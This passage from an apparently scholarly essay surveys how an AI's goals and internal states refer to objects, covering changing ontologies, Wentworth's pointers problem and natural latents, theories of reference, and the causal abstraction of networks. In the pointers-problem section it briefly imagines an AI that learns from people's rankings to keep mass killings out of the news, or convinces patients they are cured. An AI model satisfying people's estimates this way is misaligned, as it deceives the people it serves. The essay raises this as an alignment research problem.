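| Value if the goal was old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as one would hope, but a goal about old place 2 becomes less precise because the new middle place gets half the value.

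Symmetry causes a worse problem. Suppose a pump in a closed greenhouse waters one of two identical roses at a time. In the old model, the state is *a* when the gardener's rose gets the water and *b* when the other rose does. The agent can wait, which keeps the state the same, or press a switch, which changes it. Its sensor detects only that the pump is running. The goal assigns 1 to *a* and 0 to *b*. The new model has states *c* and *d*, which follow the same rules.

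| Mapping | Mismatch | Value of *c* | Value of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* is *a*, *d* is *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *c* is *b*, *d* is *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half each | 8 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both definite mappings are perfect, but they give the agent opposite goals. The undecided mapping scores badly because it makes every prediction about the next state a 50/50 guess. There are eight such predictions (two states, two actions and two directions of translation), and each adds a penalty of 1 bit. The formula therefore gives a better score to a definite mapping even when there is no reason to prefer one over the other. The random starting point of the search would determine which rose the agent waters.

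The corridor has no such tie because the actions "left" and "right" and the sensor distinguish its ends, even though they are mirror images. Any observable difference between the roses would also break the tie. If the sensor detected a scent 90% of the time in *a* and *c*, and 10% of the time in *b* and *d*, the swapped mapping would score about 10 bits.

The gardener's name for the rose can't break the tie, because de Blanc requires the mapping to depend only on the structure of the models, not on labels. Marking the current state in both models would break it, but the formula has no term for a starting state. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also maps states of the whole world rather than objects, so a garden with many roses would need a state for every arrangement of them.

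### Following a flower through a simulation

Wentworth (2020), in *Pointing to a Flower*, does assume a mark at the start. A user of a detailed simulation of a garden draws a boundary around one flower at time zero. From then on, a program has to keep track of that flower, for example by listing the particles in it at any moment. It may return an error once the flower has rotted away. Several simple definitions fail:

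| The flower is | Problem |
|---|---|
| the molecules inside the boundary at time zero | A living flower constantly replaces its molecules. |
| whatever is inside that region later | The flower may move. |
| whatever looks like the flower at time zero | It may bloom or wilt, and other flowers may look the same. |
| an instance of a recurring pattern | There may be no other flowers. |
| the dense region connected to the original one | Somebody may put the flower in a bucket of water. |
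| membranes containing matching DNA | Cloned plants share their DNA, and a flower can outlast its cell membranes when a microscopist expands it. |

Wentworth proposes drawing a boundary through time as well as space, and choosing it by how much information crosses it. Let X be everything inside the boundary and Y everything far away. Noise in between destroys most of the detail in X, so only a summary f(X) is relevant to Y. The best boundary is one where small changes to the boundary would make the summary longer.

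Suppose that distant things depend on 1,000 bits about the flower's shape and colour, and the arrangement of its cells takes a million bits to describe. If the boundary follows the flower, the summary needs 1,000 bits. If the boundary stays in place while the flower moves far outside it, the summary may need a million bits more, because the arrangement of the cells when the flower was inside predicts their arrangement later. Wentworth also adds the boundary's complexity to the score, to exclude absurdly intricate boundaries.

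The flower's molecules can change as long as its structure lasts, and a similar-looking flower has different inner details. The agent needs only a model in which the flower has some inner structure that stays much the same from day to day, and it doesn't need to know the details of that structure.

Wentworth expects the definition to still apply after a switch from a classical simulation to a quantum one, because it is about information rather than molecules. That would answer the question about the gardener's rose, provided that somebody can also draw the starting boundary in the new model. This is easy if both models have the same space and time. If nothing in the new model clearly corresponded to places, somebody would first have to translate the boundary.

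Commenters pointed out that the method may find too many objects, since a petal, for example, should also have a minimal boundary. Wentworth accepts this and relies on the user's starting boundary to select the whole flower. Wentworth also expects the method to exclude arbitrary regions, such as the north half of a flower or a particular cubic metre of air, since there is no natural way to say where that cubic metre is five minutes later.

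The flower minus one cell is a harder case. Wentworth agrees that people could keep track of it if someone pointed it out, so it may count as an object. But Wentworth also wants a roughly drawn boundary to settle on the nearest minimum. If there is a minimum for every missing cell, a rough boundary could settle on the wrong one. The gardener would hardly care about a missing cell but might care about a missing bud.

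Another difficulty is that objects can split. When a bacterium divides, or when someone builds a second ship from the discarded planks of a repaired one, several boundaries fit the same start. Wentworth replies that there are then several reasonable notions of the object, and the relevant one depends on which far-away things matter. This is sensible for describing the world but leaves a goal incomplete. A gardener who divides a plant and replants both halves still has to tell the agent whether to protect one half or both.

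The proposal isn't a working program. Wentworth suggested testing it on a simulated wave, which moves and changes shape while different particles pass through it.

### When the object exists only in a model

A better boundary around an object doesn't help if the new model contains no such object. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human goals mostly concern *latent variables*, which a model infers instead of observing directly. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Their goal is about the friend, a person in their model whom they take to be real. It isn't about their own estimate of the friend's happiness, since a false belief wouldn't satisfy them. Nor is it directly about quantum fields, since people had such hopes before anyone knew about quantum fields. People can also have goals about things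 that may not be real, as when somebody wants ghosts to be happy.

An AI that has a better model than the person it is helping may therefore make wrong predictions if it uses the person's model, but if it uses its own, the goal may have nothing to refer to. Satisfying the person's estimate doesn't solve this either. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from how they rank them. It might learn that they prefer that mass killings stay out of the news. The *pointers problem* is to define what it means for variables in the world, or in another model, to correspond to a latent variable, and to find which ones do, if any.

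*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) uses depression as a less extreme example than ghosts. People speak of depression as one hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. An AI that modelled each symptom separately might have no variable for depression. It should still be able to help people with depression, without merely convincing them that they are cured and without going back to their cruder model.

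Demski objects to simply looking for the most faithful translation between the two models, because even the best one available may be bad, and then the AI should fail gracefully instead of using it. Demski would use the person's own beliefs as the standard. A patient can trust a psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are more than their own. Similarly, a person might conclude that an AI's estimates track what they care about better than their own do. The AI then doesn't have to share the person's variable, but the method is only as good as the person's judgment about whom to trust.

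Even so, after some changes of model, no correspondence between the old model and the new one can settle what the goal should become. Demski imagines people who follow rules about honesty and family duty to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learn that ghosts don't exist, they could keep all the rules, drop them, or keep only those they would have accepted anyway. They might not trust their first reaction and might want help thinking the question through.

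A single object can also turn out to be many. Someone who has promised to protect "this flower", a daisy, might learn from botany that it is not one flower but a head of many tiny ones. Nearly everyone would transfer the promise to the whole head, and the reason is clear without a mapping formula. It would be harder to decide what the promise requires if half of the tiny flowers had died.

### What two models must have in common

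Wentworth's later work asks when a translation is certain to exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. The result uses three conditions:

- *Agreement.* Both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation.* Each agent's latent variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations. Given its value, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
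- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone determines Alice's latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent variable is *natural* if it satisfies mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of whatever variable Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

Bob's variable must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. If each observation determines Alice's variable, that variable is part of what they have in common, so Bob's must determine it too. Conversely, suppose that any variable Bob could use determines Alice's. Bob could use X₁ or X₂, since either one trivially accounts for the connection, so Alice's variable must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

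The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any moderately large portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of distant portions are almost independent of each other. De Blanc introduced the problem of changing ontologies with an agent that has to maintain a temperature and then replaces classical physics with quantum physics. The theorem gives good reason to expect that this goal can be translated into the new model.

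Real cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. If Bob's variable fails mediation by ε₁ bits and Alice's fails redundancy by ε₂ bits, then Bob's leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about hers. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Alice's variable is whether most of the first batch were heads, and Bob's is the bias. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so ε₂ is 0.058 bits. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε₁ is 0. Bob's variable therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

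However, a natural latent doesn't always exist. The agreement condition is also restrictive, because the guarantee covers only observations that the old model predicted as well as the new one, and an agent usually replaces its model when the old one makes wrong predictions. The guarantee establishes that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it inside a network, so the problem of unknown representation remains.

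The theorem is narrower than the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes this hypothesis.

### One rose or its pattern

The theorem can apply to features of an individual. Wentworth and Lorell expect that if something in a system stays constant while everything else gets scrambled, it is an approximate natural latent between the system's earlier and later states. The pattern of veins in a rose's petals is a plausible example, because photographs taken in the morning and in the evening would both show it.

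But only the pattern carries over, not the particular rose. Suppose two identical-looking roses are in two pots, and somebody may have swapped them at noon. Let Alice's variable include which pot now holds the gardener's rose. The evening photograph doesn't determine this, and if the chance of a swap was one half, it leaves one full bit of uncertainty. Redundancy therefore fails, and Bob can make the same predictions without any variable that reveals where the gardener's rose is.

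This is also true of the two red balls when nobody can detect their weights. But if somebody feels a ball before it rolls behind the screen and pushes it several times after it comes out, either observation alone nearly determines whether it is the heavy one. Its weight is then an approximate natural latent. The theorem therefore applies to an individual object only through lasting features that both observations reveal, and these features identify the object only if no other object shares them. Whether anything else could determine which object a state refers to is a general question about reference.

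Researchers have not fully worked out the distinction between an individual object and its category. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for relying on a few examples, such as gases and the category of dogs, and for connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. It lists cases that need careful treatment, including a particular ball, balls in general, a particular dog, and dogs in general.

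Wentworth and Lorell report no experiments on trained networks. They cite evidence that different networks often develop similar representations, but to motivate the theorem, not to test it. De Blanc's corridor used hand-written models.

The two balls would make a good test. Researchers could train two networks of different designs on the same videos, use patching to find a state in one network that represents the hidden ball, and then try to predict that state from the other network's activations. The theorem gives a reason to expect this to work if the ball's weight affects how it moves both before and after it passes behind the screen, but not if the balls always behave identically.

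## Logical accounts of reference compared with what networks do

In a logical model, a name refers to an object because whoever builds the model assigns that object to the name. Nobody does this for the states of a trained network. If a state refers to one particular ball, rather than to anything that resembles it, it must do so because of some fact about the network or its history.

### Three theories of what fixes reference

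Suppose an agent with a camera watches a heavy red ball roll behind a screen and forms an internal state to represent it. Someone behind the screen then replaces the ball with a hollow one that looks the same. Philosophers with different theories of reference disagree about which ball the state now represents.

On a *descriptive* theory, the agent's internal state stands for whatever fits the information stored in it. "Red ball behind the screen" fits the hollow ball, while "heavy ball that used to be on the left" fits the original. On a *causal-historical* theory, the state stands for the original ball because that ball produced it. On a *functional* theory, the state stands for whatever the agent had to keep track of to succeed in training. If any red ball earned the reward, the state doesn't stand for one ball more than the other. If only the heavy ball earned it, the state stands for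 that ball and is now wrong about where it is.

Descriptive theories were popular until Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam attacked them in the 1970s. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) give an example in this tradition in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Luke, a logic student, has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the claim, a descriptive theory implies that he has said something true about Gödel, because the only substantial thing he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel. Most people would say that he has said something false about Peano. His use of the name leads back to Peano through the article he read and its sources. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks would have no such connection and would not be about anyone.

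Neither Luke nor a language model trained on that sentence has ever met Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's training text consists of words with histories of use, and that these histories may be enough for the model's own words to refer. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the way this requires. The fact that it seems to converse normally is some evidence that it does.

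Their argument is about the words a model produces, so applying it to the model's internal states takes a further step. It also implies that the name "Bob", in the example where Bob fills a jar with beer, refers to no one, because no real Bob stands at the start of the chain. Yet a model may well keep track of this Bob with the same mechanism it uses when it reads about real people.

In the camera agent, light travels from the ball through the lens to the sensor, and every link in this chain helps cause the agent's state. A causal theory of reference therefore has to explain why the state refers to the ball rather than to the ball's front surface or the image on the sensor.

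In the mental files framework, a file refers to an object through a relation that regularly supplies information about that object. Recanati calls such relations "epistemically rewarding". Cappelen and Dever consider applying this to their credit-scoring network, which receives about 100,000 numbers about a customer, Lucie. An obvious candidate for the relation is her application, because the numbers came from her accounts. They would still be Lucie's numbers even if a typing error made them fit another customer better. But the framework gives no clear answer when the source of a file's information changes. If two slots in a video model swap the balls they track, each slot then mixes information from both balls and may no longer have a single referent.

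### What a state is for

Another proposal is that internal states represent things by sharing their structure. For example, a language model's activations for various cities might have an arrangement that resembles the cities on a map. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such correspondences are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain anything the frog does.

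Williams therefore adds two conditions. Later processing must be sensitive to the internal structure, which patching can test, and the system's success must depend on how well that structure matches the things it supposedly represents. The system's history determines what counts as success. For example, a frog snaps at any small black thing that flies past, but the habit survived because those things were usually food, so a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake.

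For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", but a model that human raters have also trained to give accurate answers fails. Williams points out that even the first model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting what people write. Researchers could test this on cases where the facts differ from the word statistics. For example, "Australia" may appear with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". They would adjust the model's activations to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs, and see which adjustment improves the predictions more.

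A maze agent's success depends on the cheese itself, so the functional theory applies to it more directly. But the agent can succeed with any piece of cheese, just as a Sokoban agent can put any box on a target. On this theory, a state stands for a particular individual only if success in training depended on which individual it was. This is close to Nayebi's condition for when an agent must remember a difference.

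Function also helps to define error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three criteria for a representation: it carries information about something, the system uses that information, and it can be wrong. The third is harder to meet than it looks. When a language model's "remove tag" makes it leave out the wrong ring, we could say that the tag misrepresents that ring as removed, or that it correctly represents "the text removes something called a ring". The second description fits the model's behaviour better, but under that description the tag is never wrong. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that calling such a case an error means preferring a simpler description of the system over a more accurate one. One reason to prefer the simpler description here is that the model's task was to list what is in the box.

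### Can a model's words mean anything at all?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita sees what is plainly a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else takes her to mean the cricket bat. Yet what she said seems false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. They extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous, because any set of marks has infinitely many possible interpretations and something about the speakers has to select one.

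Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a speaker's intentions might matter for reference, but not demanding ones. For example, Luke intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but the word still refers to Peano. They find it more plausible that a speaker only has to intend the word to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can sometimes borrow a meaning, as when Sita repeats an overheard remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat was meant. They consider this rare among people, but a language model might borrow meaning every time it uses a word.

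Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the idea of borrowed meaning. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier intends nothing. If a program copies single words at random from a library, the words still refer, but the strings they form mean nothing as a whole. On this view, a language model's new sentences can mean something because they are intelligible, and they are intelligible because the model learned from intelligible text.

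New names are a harder case. Asked to invent a name for a historical figure, GPT-4 described a "Marion Starlight" who helped to lead the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the model can't have borrowed the reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald say the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for him. They conclude that such cases are some evidence for intentions, at least for anyone who takes seriously *interpretationism*, the view that a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough.

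Research on internal states could narrow this dispute. Llama 2's activations distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the state. If patching in the activations for a flying bat changed how a model went on to describe "the bat", a fact about the model would play the same role as Sita's intention. But this wouldn't answer the more general objection that any set of marks has infinitely many interpretations, which also applies to the activations.

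### The permutation argument

Putnam made this problem precise. In the logical model of the two balls and the screen, we can shift every object by replacing d₁ with d₃, d₂ with d₁, and d₃ with d₂ throughout the interpretation.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| a | d₁, the left ball | d₃, the screen |
| b | d₂, the right ball | d₁, the left ball |
| s | d₃, the screen | d₂, the right ball |
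| Ball, Red | {d₁, d₂} | {d₃, d₁} |
| Heavy | {d₁} | {d₃} |
| Behind | {⟨d₁, d₃⟩} | {⟨d₃, d₂⟩} |

Heavy(a) is still true, because the screen is now in the set for "Heavy". Behind(a, s) is still true and Heavy(b) is still false. Every other sentence in the language also keeps its truth value, so even a complete list of the true sentences can't determine that "a" refers to the left ball.

Putnam argued that adding the sentence "the left ball caused the use of a" doesn't settle what "a" refers to, because "caused" can be reinterpreted along with everything else. His critics replied that a causal theory requires an actual causal link between the name and the ball, not a true sentence about causation. David Lewis instead suggested that reference favours natural groupings of objects, so a set that contains only the screen is a poor candidate for the meaning of "heavy".

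Researchers can test the causal link in a network by moving the left ball and the screen separately. If the state for a changes when the left ball moves but not when the screen does, the shifted interpretation is wrong. However, this test assumes they already know which part of the activations is the state for a.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Geiger and colleagues say that a network implements an algorithm if its activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. Distributed alignment search looks for such translations. Whether a network counts as implementing a given algorithm depends on which translations are allowed.

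A hypothetical network is given a scene with two balls, one heavy and one hollow, and must identify which kind is hidden. It numbers the four possible cases and looks up the answer.

| Heavy ball | Hidden ball | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 | heavy |
| a | b | 2 | hollow |
| b | a | 3 | hollow |
| b | b | 4 | heavy |

We can translate each activation into the pair of letters in its row. If we start from case 1, change the hidden ball from a to b and translate back, the activation becomes 2 and the answer correctly changes to "hollow". The network is only a lookup table, but every such swap works, so it appears to have a separate variable for the hidden ball. A different translation of the same four activations fits an algorithm that checks whether the two letters match and never stores which ball is hidden.

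In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activations in each layer lead to each possible answer, that the network's neurons can be grouped in the order the algorithm needs, and that the network already solves the task. Under these conditions, an unrestricted translation can align the network perfectly with any algorithm for that task, because it can recover the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set new activations that produce the required answer.

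Sutter and colleagues found such alignments even for networks that couldn't do the task. They gave Pythia language models texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Nonlinear translations also aligned the smaller models with the algorithm, and they aligned models of every size perfectly while their weights were still random. A random network can't have learned the algorithm, so it must have come from the translation.

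### Which restrictions help

Researchers usually restrict the translations to linear ones, such as rotations. Rotating a single number can at most change its sign, so the lookup table no longer has a separate part for the hidden ball. In the Pythia experiment, linear translations gave a near-perfect alignment only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained.

The reason for this restriction is that the next layer computes weighted sums, so it can use linear information directly. But networks can also store information in other forms. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks in which the direction of a vector encodes a symbol and its length encodes the symbol's position. They knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but say they can't justify this formally.

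*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can also mislead by connecting causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the proposed variable. With a somewhat more flexible translation, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several translations between the same network and algorithm can be valid. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching effects alone don't reveal where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, researchers have to assign each one a separate part of the network, possibly after a rotation.

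Testing a translation on new kinds of case is better motivated than requiring it to be linear. If a state stands for the hidden ball, a translation found with red balls should also work with blue ones. When Sutter and colleagues fitted their nonlinear translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Their translations did generalise to new examples of the same kind, however, so somebody still has to decide which new cases count. Repeating the search on an untrained network is another check, for the same reason as with probes.

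Some results do not depend on a search. Feng and Steinhardt swapped binding IDs using only average activations, so a flexible translation could not have created the pattern they found.

### Thoughts with reusable parts

Even if a network has states that refer to individuals, it might not combine them as logic does. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thinking requires reusable parts. Anyone who can think that Bob pays Carla can also think that Carla pays Bob, as we would expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different roles. A network with one unit for each whole thought could have either thought without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that neural networks either fail to explain this ability or explain it only by implementing a system of symbols.

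Paul Smolensky's reply was that a network can combine parts and roles by multiplying vectors. Let Bob be (1, 2) and Carla (3, 1), and let the role of payer be (1, 1) and the role of payee (1, −1). The *tensor product* of a person and a role contains every product of a number from one and a number from the other:

- Bob as payer: (1, 1) in the first row and (2, 2) in the second
- Carla as payee: (3, −3) and (1, −1)
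- the sum, "Bob pays Carla": (4, −2) and (3, 1)

The same method gives (4, 2) and (3, −1) for "Carla pays Bob". Adding the two people without roles would give (4, 3) in both cases. To find the payer in the first thought, multiply each row by the payer vector, add up, and divide by 2:

(4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/2 = 1 and (3 × 1 + 1 × 1)/2 = 2,

which is Bob. Using the payee vector gives (3, 1), which is Carla.

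None of the four numbers belongs to Bob alone. Fodor objected that Bob is therefore not part of the representation in the way the word "Bob" is part of a sentence, and so can't cause anything. That objection looks weaker now that researchers can swap one component of a distributed code without changing the rest. In Saanum and colleagues' simulators, objects also shared neurons but were still separable.

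A more practical drawback is size, since if people and roles each take 100 numbers, their product takes 10,000, and a thought within a thought takes more. Language models avoid some of this growth by keeping a separate vector for each token. In the codes found for people and their drinks, the models add a binding ID to the code for a word instead of multiplying the two. In this respect a transformer is closer to the symbol system that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

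Representations built from reusable parts don't necessarily distinguish individuals. If two red balls share the same "red ball" vector, a tensor product can bind that vector to each ball's role, but the resulting representation stays the same when the balls swap roles. Distinguishing them requires a separate vector for each ball, or a description that fits only one of them.

### Does an agent need pointers?

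A *pointer*, in this context, is a label that stands for one object and isn't itself a description. The constant a in the logical model is one. It can seem that an agent doesn't need pointers, because predicate logic can replace them with descriptions. "The ball behind the screen is heavy" becomes

∃x(Ball(x) ∧ Behind(x) ∧ Heavy(x) ∧ ∀y(Ball(y) ∧ Behind(y) → y = x)),

or in words, exactly one ball is behind the screen, and it is heavy. Proper names can go the same way. "Clark Kent" becomes a predicate that is true of whoever is Clark Kent.

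One argument for translating constants into descriptions is that an agent can be wrong about what exists. A constant must refer to exactly one member of the domain, but the agent might have seen a reflection, or two balls that it took for one. It seems to have the same belief in these cases as it would if there were one ball. With a description, the belief is false if nothing, or more than one thing, fits. On this view, only the agent's own experiences need direct labels, and the ball is described as whatever is causing a particular experience.

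The variable x means nothing outside its own sentence, so if the agent stores "a ball is behind the screen" and later "a ball has a scratch", nothing records whether both are about the same ball. The agent could put everything it learns about the ball into one long sentence, or repeat a description that singles out the ball each time. But descriptions go out of date as objects move, and two identical balls may differ only in their histories. The agent would then need a description like "the ball that was on the left before the first one moved", and eventually something much longer. Giving the ball a lasting label is easier, though if the label turns out to cover two balls, the agent has to divide its stored information between them.

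Descriptions may be enough to express what the agent believes, while labels make the beliefs easier to use and update. The pointers that Prakash and colleagues found in language models don't settle whether an agent needs labels, because they lead to an address in the text rather than directly to an object.

### Updating as the information arrives

*Discourse representation theory*, which Hans Kamp introduced in 1981, combines lasting labels with descriptions. Each sentence adds to a record of labels and conditions. For "A woman fills a jar. She drinks from it", the record grows like this:

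| After | Labels | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | x, y | woman(x), jar(y), fills(x, y) |
| Second sentence | x, y, z, w | the same, with drinks-from(z, w), z = x, w = y |

The record is true if some way of matching its labels to real objects meets all its conditions. Within the record, x works like a pointer, and each sentence can add information to it. When someone checks the record against the world, x works like the variable in "there is an x". The record therefore makes sense even if the woman is fictional.

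An identity statement such as "The reporter is the pilot" simply adds a condition of the form x = y to the record and leaves both labels in place, much as Recanati describes linking two files. For "I don't have a car", the car's label goes into a separate part of the record, under the negation, where a later "it" normally can't be linked to that label.

Changes of state are harder to represent. If the woman empties the jar, the theory needs conditions with times attached, so that the jar is full at one time and empty at a later one. The old condition stays in the record, so determining what is in the jar now requires finding the latest condition. A left-to-right language model likewise can't revise what it stored at earlier words.

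The theory and the language models tested on boxes differ in when they combine information. The theory links "it" to the jar as soon as the second sentence arrives, and that link is then available for answering every later question. The models seem to combine much of the information only when a question names a box. Both methods can produce the same answers, so the theory could be right about what a text means even if a model never builds the record the theory describes.

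An agent can leave the work until later only while the earlier information is still available. If it sees one camera frame at a time and doesn't store old frames, it has to keep track of the hidden ball in its own state, as Loci-Looped does. Although Kamp's theory is about language, its step-by-step updating describes such an agent better than it describes most language models.
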